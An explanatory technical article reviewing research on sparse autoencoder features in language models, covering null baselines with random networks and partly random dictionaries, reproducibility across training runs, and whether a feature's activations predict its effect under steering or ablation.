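A feature can fire on one coherent pattern, have an accurate label and score well on clean examples, yet still reflect the text rather than anything the language model learned. Text is sparse and patterned before any network processes it. For example, most sentences don't contain Arabic script, legal language or mentions of nature. An autoencoder trained to find sparse patterns will find some in any network that passes on information about its input, even if that network can't predict words.

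Researchers use null baselines to find out how much of a score comes from the text. They repeat the measurement on something that should contain no learned features, such as a network with random weights. If features score 0.87 on average in the trained model and 0.60 in the random network, learning probably explains much of the gap. If they average 0.87 in both, the score is not evidence of learning.

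### Why an untrained network can have interpretable features

A language model starts by looking up a vector for each token. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but "nature" gets the same random vector every time it appears. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that vector, and the label "the word 'nature'" would then predict the feature's activations almost perfectly.

The random layers that follow don't have to destroy this structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues show why with a simple model. Let $z$ be a long list of sparse properties of the text, and let each column of $D$ be the direction that represents one property. The network's input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A layer that multiplies this by random weights $W$ produces

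$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The sparse properties are still there, and each now has a direction given by a column of $WD$. An autoencoder can be trained to find these directions, just as it can for a trained model.

Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks. The outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. A random network may therefore preserve the sparse structure of text, add some of its own, or both. They do not determine which effect matters more.

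### A shuffled one-layer model

Anthropic's researchers ran a control of this kind in 2023 on their one-layer model. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their arrangement, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. This conclusion depends on their own reading of the features, which they published so that others could check.

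### Larger random networks with similar scores

Heap and colleagues ran a much broader test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | Every weight, drawn to match the mean and variance of its trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | The same, except that the vectors for input and output tokens keep their trained values |
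| Before training | Every weight, at the value it had when training began |
| Noise control | The weights are trained, but each token gets a new random vector every time it appears |

The last version should fail. "Nature" has no consistent vector there, so an autoencoder has nothing stable to find.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and tested the labels with fuzzing. They measured how often the scorer ranked a random activating example above a random non-activating one, so guessing would give 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random versions were also closer to each other in reconstruction quality than either was to the noise control.

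The noise control also gives some evidence that the scorer didn't rely mostly on the shortcuts that Chen found in fuzzing examples. If it had relied mostly on where the marks were, it should have done well on the noise control too.

Loss recovered, a common measure, can't be used in this comparison. It depends on how well the language model predicts text with its original activations, and a random network predicts badly with either the original activations or their reconstructions.

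### Why the two controls disagree

According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores distinguished the trained one-layer model from the random one well in 2023. In their own results, random versions of the small model Pythia-70M also scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew.

The size of the dictionaries may be part of the reason. Each had 64 features for every entry in the activation vector, which gives 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary had enough features to give each token its own, and it had enough to do so several times over. The 2023 autoencoders were also applied to a layer of neurons, whereas the Pythia autoencoders were applied to the residual stream, which includes each token's own vector. Token identity is probably easier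 to recover from the residual stream.

The result also depends on how the features are judged. Anthropic's researchers read the features and treated the single-token ones separately, whereas an average score counts every feature equally, including single-token features, which are about the easiest kind to label. A commenter made this point about the paper's first version in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, and added that all three sample features that version showed for random networks were single-token features. Another commenter blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse.

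An invented example shows how the average can hide such a difference:

| Network | Single-token features | Their mean score | Other features | Their mean score | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 0.95 | 20% | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Trained | 50% | 0.95 | 50% | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The overall mean scores are equal, but the trained network has many more features that respond to something other than a single word, and the labels for those features work much better.

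### How widely a feature's activation spreads over tokens

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each feature, they added up its activation on each distinct token across its top examples. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the feature is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "nature" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

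| Version | Fuzzing score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | About as high in the larger models | Tends to be lower, without the rise |
| Noise control | Near guessing | High throughout |

We would expect entropy to rise in trained models if later layers represent more abstract things. But high entropy isn't enough, because the noise control has it too. A feature also needs a label that accurately describes when it activates.

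Entropy also misses some of what a model learns. The invented feature for "the" in writing about machine learning fires on only one token, so its entropy is 0, the same as that of a feature that fires on every "the". Telling them apart requires looking at the context. The measure also uses only top examples. The researchers call it preliminary, but it does show a real difference despite the tied scores.

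They also limit their main claim. They argue that a high average score can't establish that autoencoders find anything in trained models beyond what they find in random ones, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more. One could even argue that an autoencoder describes a random network correctly, since the network really does perform the simple computation of passing on the sparse structure of its input.

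Heap and colleagues also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extract meaningful structure from chess games considerably better when the network is trained than when its weights are random. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, may not be sparse in the input.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A null baseline can also leave the language model alone and randomise the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues did this in three ways, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features:

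- In the frozen-decoder version, each feature's direction $d_i$ stays at a random starting value. The encoder learns when the feature should fire.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random. The autoencoder learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

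If the usual measures detect learned features, fully trained autoencoders should score much higher than all three baselines. The paper's main comparisons are close: 0.90 for full training against 0.87 for the baselines on interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing.

The interpretability score is GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at using a feature's label to sort 100 texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Probing measures how well the single most informative feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both. Causal editing tests whether copying feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language spoken there.

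No one baseline produced all of these numbers, as the results for one type of autoencoder show:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version ties with the fully trained version on editing but falls behind on probing, and the frozen decoder does the reverse. The researchers drew the frozen decoder's random directions to match how real activations vary, so the directions were not completely random. Across all the comparisons in the paper's tables, the fully trained version was significantly better in 30 out of 30 for variance explained, 21 out of 30 for probing and 20 out of 30 for editing, with only three training runs per version. It is therefore generous to say that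 the baselines "match" it, though the gaps are small for dictionaries with so much left at random.

### How much the random parts can still learn

The near-tie on interpretability comes from the soft-frozen version, which can still learn a good deal because its encoder is trained without constraint. An interpretability score depends on when a feature fires, and the encoder determines that. The frozen-encoder version is a stricter control for this score because its random weights largely fix the firing pattern. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so training seems to affect whether firing patterns make sense.

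The directions have room to learn too. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The rule allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given concept. That's true, but it can lean strongly towards almost any concept, and this may be enough for an edit to work.

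Tighter limits weaken this objection but don't remove it. With the minimum similarity raised to 0.95, a direction's similarity with $u$ can be at most about 0.31, but editing still scored 0.681 and probing 0.637.

The paper gives a simpler explanation for the probing result. The test picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, and some of them will correlate with the concept by chance. The gap was somewhat larger when the probe could use five features, with the fully trained version scoring 0.849 and the best baseline 0.797.

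The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that did nothing would fail completely at the first and succeed completely at the second, for a score of about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one. That tie is more likely to mean that the edits barely worked than that random parts are as good as learned ones. The tie at 0.73 and 0.72 in layer 12 is more informative because both scores are well above 0.5.

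### Good reconstruction with few of the right features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, then checked how many of the true directions it had found.

In the simplest setting, where all directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, had a matching feature (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK, the fourth type, found 99.9% of them. The researchers think this is because TopK strictly limits the number of active features for every data point, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

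In a more realistic setting, the most common directions appeared in about 6% of data points and the rarest in about three per million. All four types of autoencoder explained around 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them common.

Reconstruction can succeed without the right features because 3,200 directions are crowded into 100 dimensions, so many different combinations produce nearly the same vector. The test may be more crowded than a real model. When 20 directions of equal strength are active in 100 dimensions, an inactive direction typically picks up interference of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$, compared with a signal of 1 for an active direction. The same calculation gives 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the first task was solvable, so crowding alone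 doesn't explain why the other three did worse.

TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where versions of it with random parts again performed almost as well as the fully trained one. The researchers conclude that TopK had succeeded because of the simplified setup.

Korznikov and colleagues made their overall claim more modest when they revised the paper, though they kept the same headline comparisons. The abstract of the first version made no exception for TopK and concluded that sparse autoencoders "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised paper describes the results as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence fits the later wording better, because a trained dictionary may still be good even if a partly random one can pass the same test.

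### Whether the same features come back

A feature that arose by chance in one training run shouldn't reappear in another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on this. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span are nevertheless similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that vary between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they fall into small groups whose shared space does recur.

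These findings are compatible. Suppose a model uses a flat plane within its activation space. One autoencoder might describe the plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonals. Both can reconstruct any point in the plane, but with different features. The plane is then reproducible across training runs, but whether there is a diagonal feature to label depends on the run.

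Ghosh and colleagues tested how much the amount of data matters. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired up the features of the two dictionaries one to one, first by encoder weights and then separately by direction. A feature had the same partner if both pairings agreed. It counted as a strict match if both cosine similarities were also at least 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

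| Tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million tokens, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. So two dictionaries can score equally well on standard measures while sharing fewer than a third of their features in the strict sense.

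The same-partner figures probably overstate how much the runs learned in common. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would almost never happen by chance, which suggests that the runs began from the same random values. Features could then be partners because they started out identical, even if they didn't learn the same thing. One of those two pairs fits this explanation well. The feature from the small run responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responds to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

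The strict figures are safer, but we don't know how many strict matches to expect when data isn't the limit. A second run with a new seed on 500 million tokens would give us that number. Without it, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from having less data and how much from the ambiguity that the seed studies found.

Finding the same feature in more than one autoencoder also doesn't rule out that the feature comes from the text rather than from what the model learned. Two autoencoders trained on the same random network would probably both learn a feature for "nature". The match between the Arabic features of two language models could also come from the text.

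### What a tie on the average leaves open

If a trained model's features have the same average score as a random network's, they aren't necessarily all artifacts, because some may do things that no feature of a random network does. For example, it's hard to see how random weights would produce the Claude 3 Sonnet feature that tracked whether a function adds numbers.

It's therefore more useful to compare a particular feature with the whole range of features in the null baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of features in a trained model score above 0.8, compared with 72% in a random one. Text alone could account for nearly all of the trained model's high scorers. Now suppose that 30% of features in the trained model and 3% in the random one score above 0.8 and also have an entropy of at least 2 bits. If text produces the same share of such features in both models, it accounts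 for about one in ten of those in the trained model.

A feature may be important in a trained model even if a random network also has it. For example, the trained model can use a feature for the word "nature" to predict what comes next, which a random network can't do. The null baseline shows only that the feature's firing pattern isn't evidence of learning.

### Passing a null test and having an effect

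*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) combines null baselines with interventions on individual features. It studies autoencoders for two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The paper links each feature to a next token that becomes unusually common when the feature fires. A feature passes the descriptive test if its token is then more than four times as common as usual.

Four kinds of fake feature served as nulls in each of the four layers: a random direction, a feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a nearly dead feature. All 16 failed the test, which is reassuring, but they were fairly easy to reject. Even the noisy copy kept relatively little of the original feature's link to its token.

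The study then took the 150 features with the strongest links in each layer and ablated them on text it hadn't used to find those links. If a feature specifically helps to predict token $C$, removing it should raise the model's loss more where $C$ comes next than elsewhere:

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in loss where $C$ comes next, and $\Delta L_{\text{other}}$ is the increase at other positions. The study counted the link as supported if $S_f$ was above 1.96 and the loss on $C$ rose. For each feature, the study also ablated up to three other features that fire about as often and as strongly but have different associated tokens.

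The study excluded 195 of the 600 features, nearly all because their token was too rare in the test text. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. A strong link between a feature's firing and the next token is therefore evidence about the feature's effect. But fewer than half of the features passed the ablation test, even though all of them had passed the descriptive test and the study had picked those with the strongest links.

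Some features may have failed because the ablation test missed their effects. To check the test's sensitivity, the study also ablated directions calculated to strongly influence the chosen token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the real features passed, so poor sensitivity doesn't seem to explain most of the failures there. But real features may have weaker effects than the calculated directions, which would make them easier to miss. In Pythia-410M, removing the calculated directions often had the wrong effect, so this check couldn't validate the test.

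The study also included the reverse intervention, switching features on where they were normally inactive. Of the features, 65% passed this test, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

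## Does what activates a feature predict what it does?

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* showed through ablations that knowing when a feature fires is not enough to know what it does.

A feature's input side is what makes it fire, and its output side is how the model's output changes when someone changes the feature. The two sides can involve different concepts.

### Input-side and output-side features

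Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compare two features of Gemma 2 models. One fires on the word "primary", and its highest logit weights are on variants of "primary". But when the researchers steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The other feature has its highest logit weights on variants of "hair", but none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are variants of "hair". Steering with it at a moderate strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

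The researchers measure the two sides with two scores, both based on the 20 tokens with the feature's highest logit weights. To get the input score, they take the most strongly activating token from each of up to 100 texts and calculate what share of these are among the 20. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the strongest activation of any feature on that prompt. The score is

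$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big(1-\frac{r'}{|V|}\Big)\,p' - \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest before the change, $p'$ and $r'$ are the same quantities after it, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The score is near 1 if the change makes one of these tokens almost certain to come next, and near 0 if they all stay unlikely.

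Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

These scores measure less than their names suggest. A feature that fires on "France" and promotes "Paris" would have an input score of 0, however reliably it fires on "France". The logit weights also leave out the later layers, so features in the middle of the model could have large effects despite their low output scores.

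The output score is still useful for choosing features to steer with. The researchers steered with each feature on 50 prompts and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Choosing random subsets of the same size did not significantly raise the average. Late layers accounted for some of the gain, but the average also rose within those layers, from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

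A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods in which a language model rates the steered text. Scores run from 0 to 2. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
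| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered features with the figures AxBench had reported. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the score was 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, so they don't show that steering works for any chosen concept. Even so, a single run on a three-word prompt identified better features for steering without any data about the concept.

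### Labels for the output side

If what activates a feature differs from what the feature does, a label based on its activating examples may describe only the former. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares these labels with ones based on the tokens that a feature promotes. People judged both labels for 100 features from *Gemma Scope* and found them similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, combining the labels gave a broader description, and in another 23% it gave a more accurate one.

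The comparison included only labels that had passed both an input-based and an output-based test, so the two kinds of label probably disagree more often across a whole dictionary.

Some labelling methods, including Neuronpedia's, use evidence about both what activates a feature and what the feature does. This helps when the two match, but a single label can hide a difference between them. Suppose a feature fires on the names of countries and promotes the names of languages. A reader who saw the label "countries and languages" would expect it to fire on "Portuguese", which it doesn't. With separate labels for what activates the feature and what it does, a reader could predict both when it fires and what happens when someone steers with it.

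### What activations alone can't determine

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by recording activations and outputs while the model runs normally. They might correlate a feature's activation with the behaviour, or compare its average activation on two groups of prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observational evidence generally can't determine what an intervention will do.

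A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 on every input that anyone has observed. Two formulas for the output then fit the data equally well:

$$F = x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = x_1 + 5x_2$$

Now a researcher steers by one unit along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which adds 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.8 to $x_2$. The output rises by 0.6 under the first formula and by 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.6 under the second. Any formula $F = x_1 + cx_2$ fits the data, whatever the number $c$, and the effect of steering is $0.6 + 0.8c$. If $c$ is −2, steering lowers the output by 1. So the data don't determine whether steering raises or lowers the output, and more inputs with $x_2 = 0$ wouldn't help.

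The quantity that the data fail to determine is the first-order effect of the edit:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^{\top}\,\nabla F(x)\big]$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the researcher's change to the activations $x$, $\nabla F(x)$ is the gradient of the output, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. In the example, $\Delta$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is $(1, c)$.

The proof applies whenever the average edit points at least partly in a direction along which the observed activations never vary. The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues found are similar, because ordinary inputs provide little evidence of what an edit along them would do.

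How much this matters depends on how often real edits leave the observed range. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the edits nearly always did. The researchers grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts in a group, so the activations in one group could vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions. This result was almost inevitable with such small groups, and a larger collection of prompts could cover many more directions.

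The proof also allows the output to depend on the activations in almost any smooth way. A real model has one particular set of weights, and anyone with access to them can calculate the gradient directly with one backward pass per prompt. Logit weights also partly avoid the problem, since they come from the model's weights and not from recorded activations. The result therefore shows that predicting a feature's effect from its activations relies on an assumption that needs testing, not that such predictions are usually bad.

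### Three reasons why a probe's prediction can be wrong

A correlation has no units of output, so it can't predict the size of an effect. Guo and colleagues therefore use a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the output as a feature's strength varies across prompts. Multiplying the line's slope by the average edit gives a predicted change, $\rho$. Its gap from the first-order effect is always the sum of three parts:

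$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Here $s$ is called the Stein residual, $c$ the omitted-variable term and $e$ the edit–gradient covariance. The paper gives an example in which each one accounts for the whole gap:

| Term | Observed inputs and output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $x$ is −1 or 1, output is $x^3$ | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, output is $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
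| Edit–gradient covariance | $x$ is 0 or 2, output is $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual appears when the output doesn't change at a constant rate. For example, a straight line through the two observed points of $x^3$, at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term appears when something else changes together with the feature. In the example, the probe assigns $x_1$ an effect that comes entirely from $x_2$. In a language model, $x_2$ could be a related feature that fires on the same texts, or the same feature on an earlier token if the probe reads only the last token.

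The edit–gradient covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity to it. Ablating a rare feature changes only the inputs on which it fires, and the model may be unusually sensitive there. In the example, ablation changes $x$ only when $x$ is 2. The slope is 1 there and 0 when $x$ is 0. The average edit times the average slope is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, but the average of the individual products is −1. Steering by a fixed amount makes the same edit on every input, so the covariance is zero.

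This last example also shows a weakness of the first-order effect. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 when $x$ is 2 and leaves it unchanged when $x$ is already 0, so the true average effect is −0.5, as the probe predicted. A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and ablating a feature can be a large change. Only experiments can settle whether gradients or probes better predict the effects of real interventions.

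### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues ran those experiments on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one public sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving the last letter of a word, and doing arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others to measure how edits changed the log-probability of the right answer. Most of the features came from FDFI, an importance test that accounts for correlations between features but uses only activations and outputs.

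The first experiment tested very small steering steps on the features with the steepest probe slopes. The gradient matched the measured effect almost perfectly and was closer than the probe in all 380 combinations of feature and task. The probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. A gradient is by definition accurate for tiny changes, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. The result is therefore better evidence of how much the probe overestimates the effect than of how useful gradients are.

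When the researchers moved the activations by a feature's full maximum activation, the gradient gave the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the FDFI features, compared with 65% to 83% for the probe. At five times the maximum, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half its own size for about two thirds or more of the features. Gradients therefore can't be relied on to predict the effects of steering as strong as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which used ten times the maximum.

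The researchers also ablated features one at a time. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct sign, and how closely its predictions correlated with the measured effects within a task:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
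| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe scores worse than chance mostly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there, whereas the ablation removes the feature from every token except the first. When the researchers used probes that average over tokens, far fewer features had a prediction of zero. But ignoring earlier tokens explains only part of the probe's error, because the averaged probes still overestimated the effects and disagreed in sign with the gradient for 16% to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of average.

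The ablations also show that a feature's average activation and average gradient can give the wrong direction for its effect. For 17% to 52% of the features, depending on the model, the covariance between activation and gradient contributed more to the first-order effect than the product of the two averages did. Adding the covariance to that product reversed its sign for 4% to 26% of the features.

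### Choosing which features to change

A feature's rank can be a poor guide to its effect, as one example in the paper shows. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

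Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results. They considered only tasks on which features chosen by gradient had a larger combined effect than those chosen by FDFI, and only this one qualified. The example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often. On a prompt about Italy in the same task, the gradient wrongly predicted that removing ten features together would make "Italian" more likely, but removing them made it less likely.

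Across 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers checked whether each method's top-ranked feature had the largest steering effect at one maximum activation. The gradient's top feature did in 16 cases, FDFI's in three and the probe's in one. Picking at random from the same candidates would succeed in about three. FDFI's ranking within its own shortlist therefore carried almost no information about which feature would have the largest effect. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because the researchers calculated it on the same prompts they used to measure the effects.

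A test on new prompts avoids that advantage. For each task, the researchers chose up to ten features by each method and ablated them together. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 cases. They had larger effects than FDFI sets in 23 cases, but the average difference was too uncertain to rule out no difference, and on Gemma 2 2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average. A good observational method can therefore produce a useful group of candidates even if it ranks them poorly within the group.

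*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach. Features whose directions are close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. This suggests also examining features similar to a top-scoring one, since the dictionary may have split one concept among them.

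### Interpretability scores and steering

The studies so far test whether a feature's activations predict its effect. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test whether dictionaries with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five autoencoder types and six sparsity levels.

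They measured interpretability by detection, which tests whether a label can be used to identify the texts that activate the feature. They measured steering with AxBench, on 100 features sampled from each dictionary. A language model gave the steered text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so high ratings on two can't make up for a very low rating on the third.

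The researchers then compared every pair of dictionaries, 4,005 in total, using Kendall's coefficient:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable dictionary was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, with a coefficient of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. At about 520 active features per token, the coefficient was −0.22, but with only 15 dictionaries, this is compatible with no relationship.

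Each dictionary gets only one interpretability score and one steering score, so this result doesn't show whether an interpretable feature steers better than an uninterpretable one from the same dictionary. Dictionaries with better average interpretability scores could be better for steering because of their uninterpretable features. The study does show that choosing a dictionary for steering by its interpretability score is only a little better than choosing at random.

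Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to choose features. They amplify each feature and measure how much this changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{after}} - C_k^{\text{before}}, \qquad C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities. The researchers prefer features with the largest change in either direction. They report that this improved steering scores by 52.52% on average over the output score of Arad and colleagues. Among features selected this way, the relationship between interpretability and steering disappeared.

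The gain may be somewhat inflated because the steering results influenced which features were chosen. The researchers divided the ranked features into groups, tried steering with them and kept the best group for each autoencoder. But both selection methods change a feature and observe the output, and neither requires knowing what activates the feature.

### Features that never fire for their concept

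*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, finds a more extreme separation between what activates a feature and what it does. It uses a toy model that represents 32 known concepts in eight dimensions, 22 of them well. For each of the 22, the audit takes the autoencoder feature with the most similar direction, presents inputs that contain only that concept, and ablates the feature. It counts a feature as causally inert if it never fires on those inputs, because ablating it then changes nothing.

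In a deliberately poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features were inert. The abstract reports this as "up to 77%" of the features that pass a standard similarity threshold of 0.90. That is misleading, because the text identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold. A more relevant result comes from a later run with stricter control of random variation, in which 3 of the 18 features above the threshold were inert in the poor autoencoder, and 2 of 22 in a good one.

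The two inert features in the good autoencoder matched their concepts almost perfectly, with cosine similarities above 0.999. The toy model had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder had learned a single feature for each line. Each of these features fired on one concept in its pair but never on the other, because its activation can't be negative. The audit measured similarity without regard to sign, so the feature counted as a match for both concepts.

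Yet these features could still control the concept for which they never fired, even though they were useless for detecting it. In the audit, pushing one of them in the negative direction raised the output for that concept by about 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

It's unclear how common this is outside toy models. The audit also tried 83 hand-written concepts on GPT-2 Small, but only seven had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5. One of those seven was inert, and with a sample that small, the true share of inert matches could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. Someone who labelled such a feature from its activating examples would never link it to the silent concept, so the error mainly affects researchers who match features by direction. A check that kept the sign would also catch the error.

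### When activations are enough

For some purposes, a feature's effect on the model's output doesn't matter. Suppose a company wants to count how many conversations mention medication, and a feature fires on nearly all of them and on few others. The count will be accurate even if ablating the feature has no effect on the model's answers. The company only needs the feature to have good specificity and sensitivity on the kind of conversations it wants to count. If the company later wants to stop the model from recommending medication by switching the feature off, it needs to test that intervention separately. The audit likewise recommends testing a feature for its intended use, and repeating the tests whenever the autoencoder is retrained.

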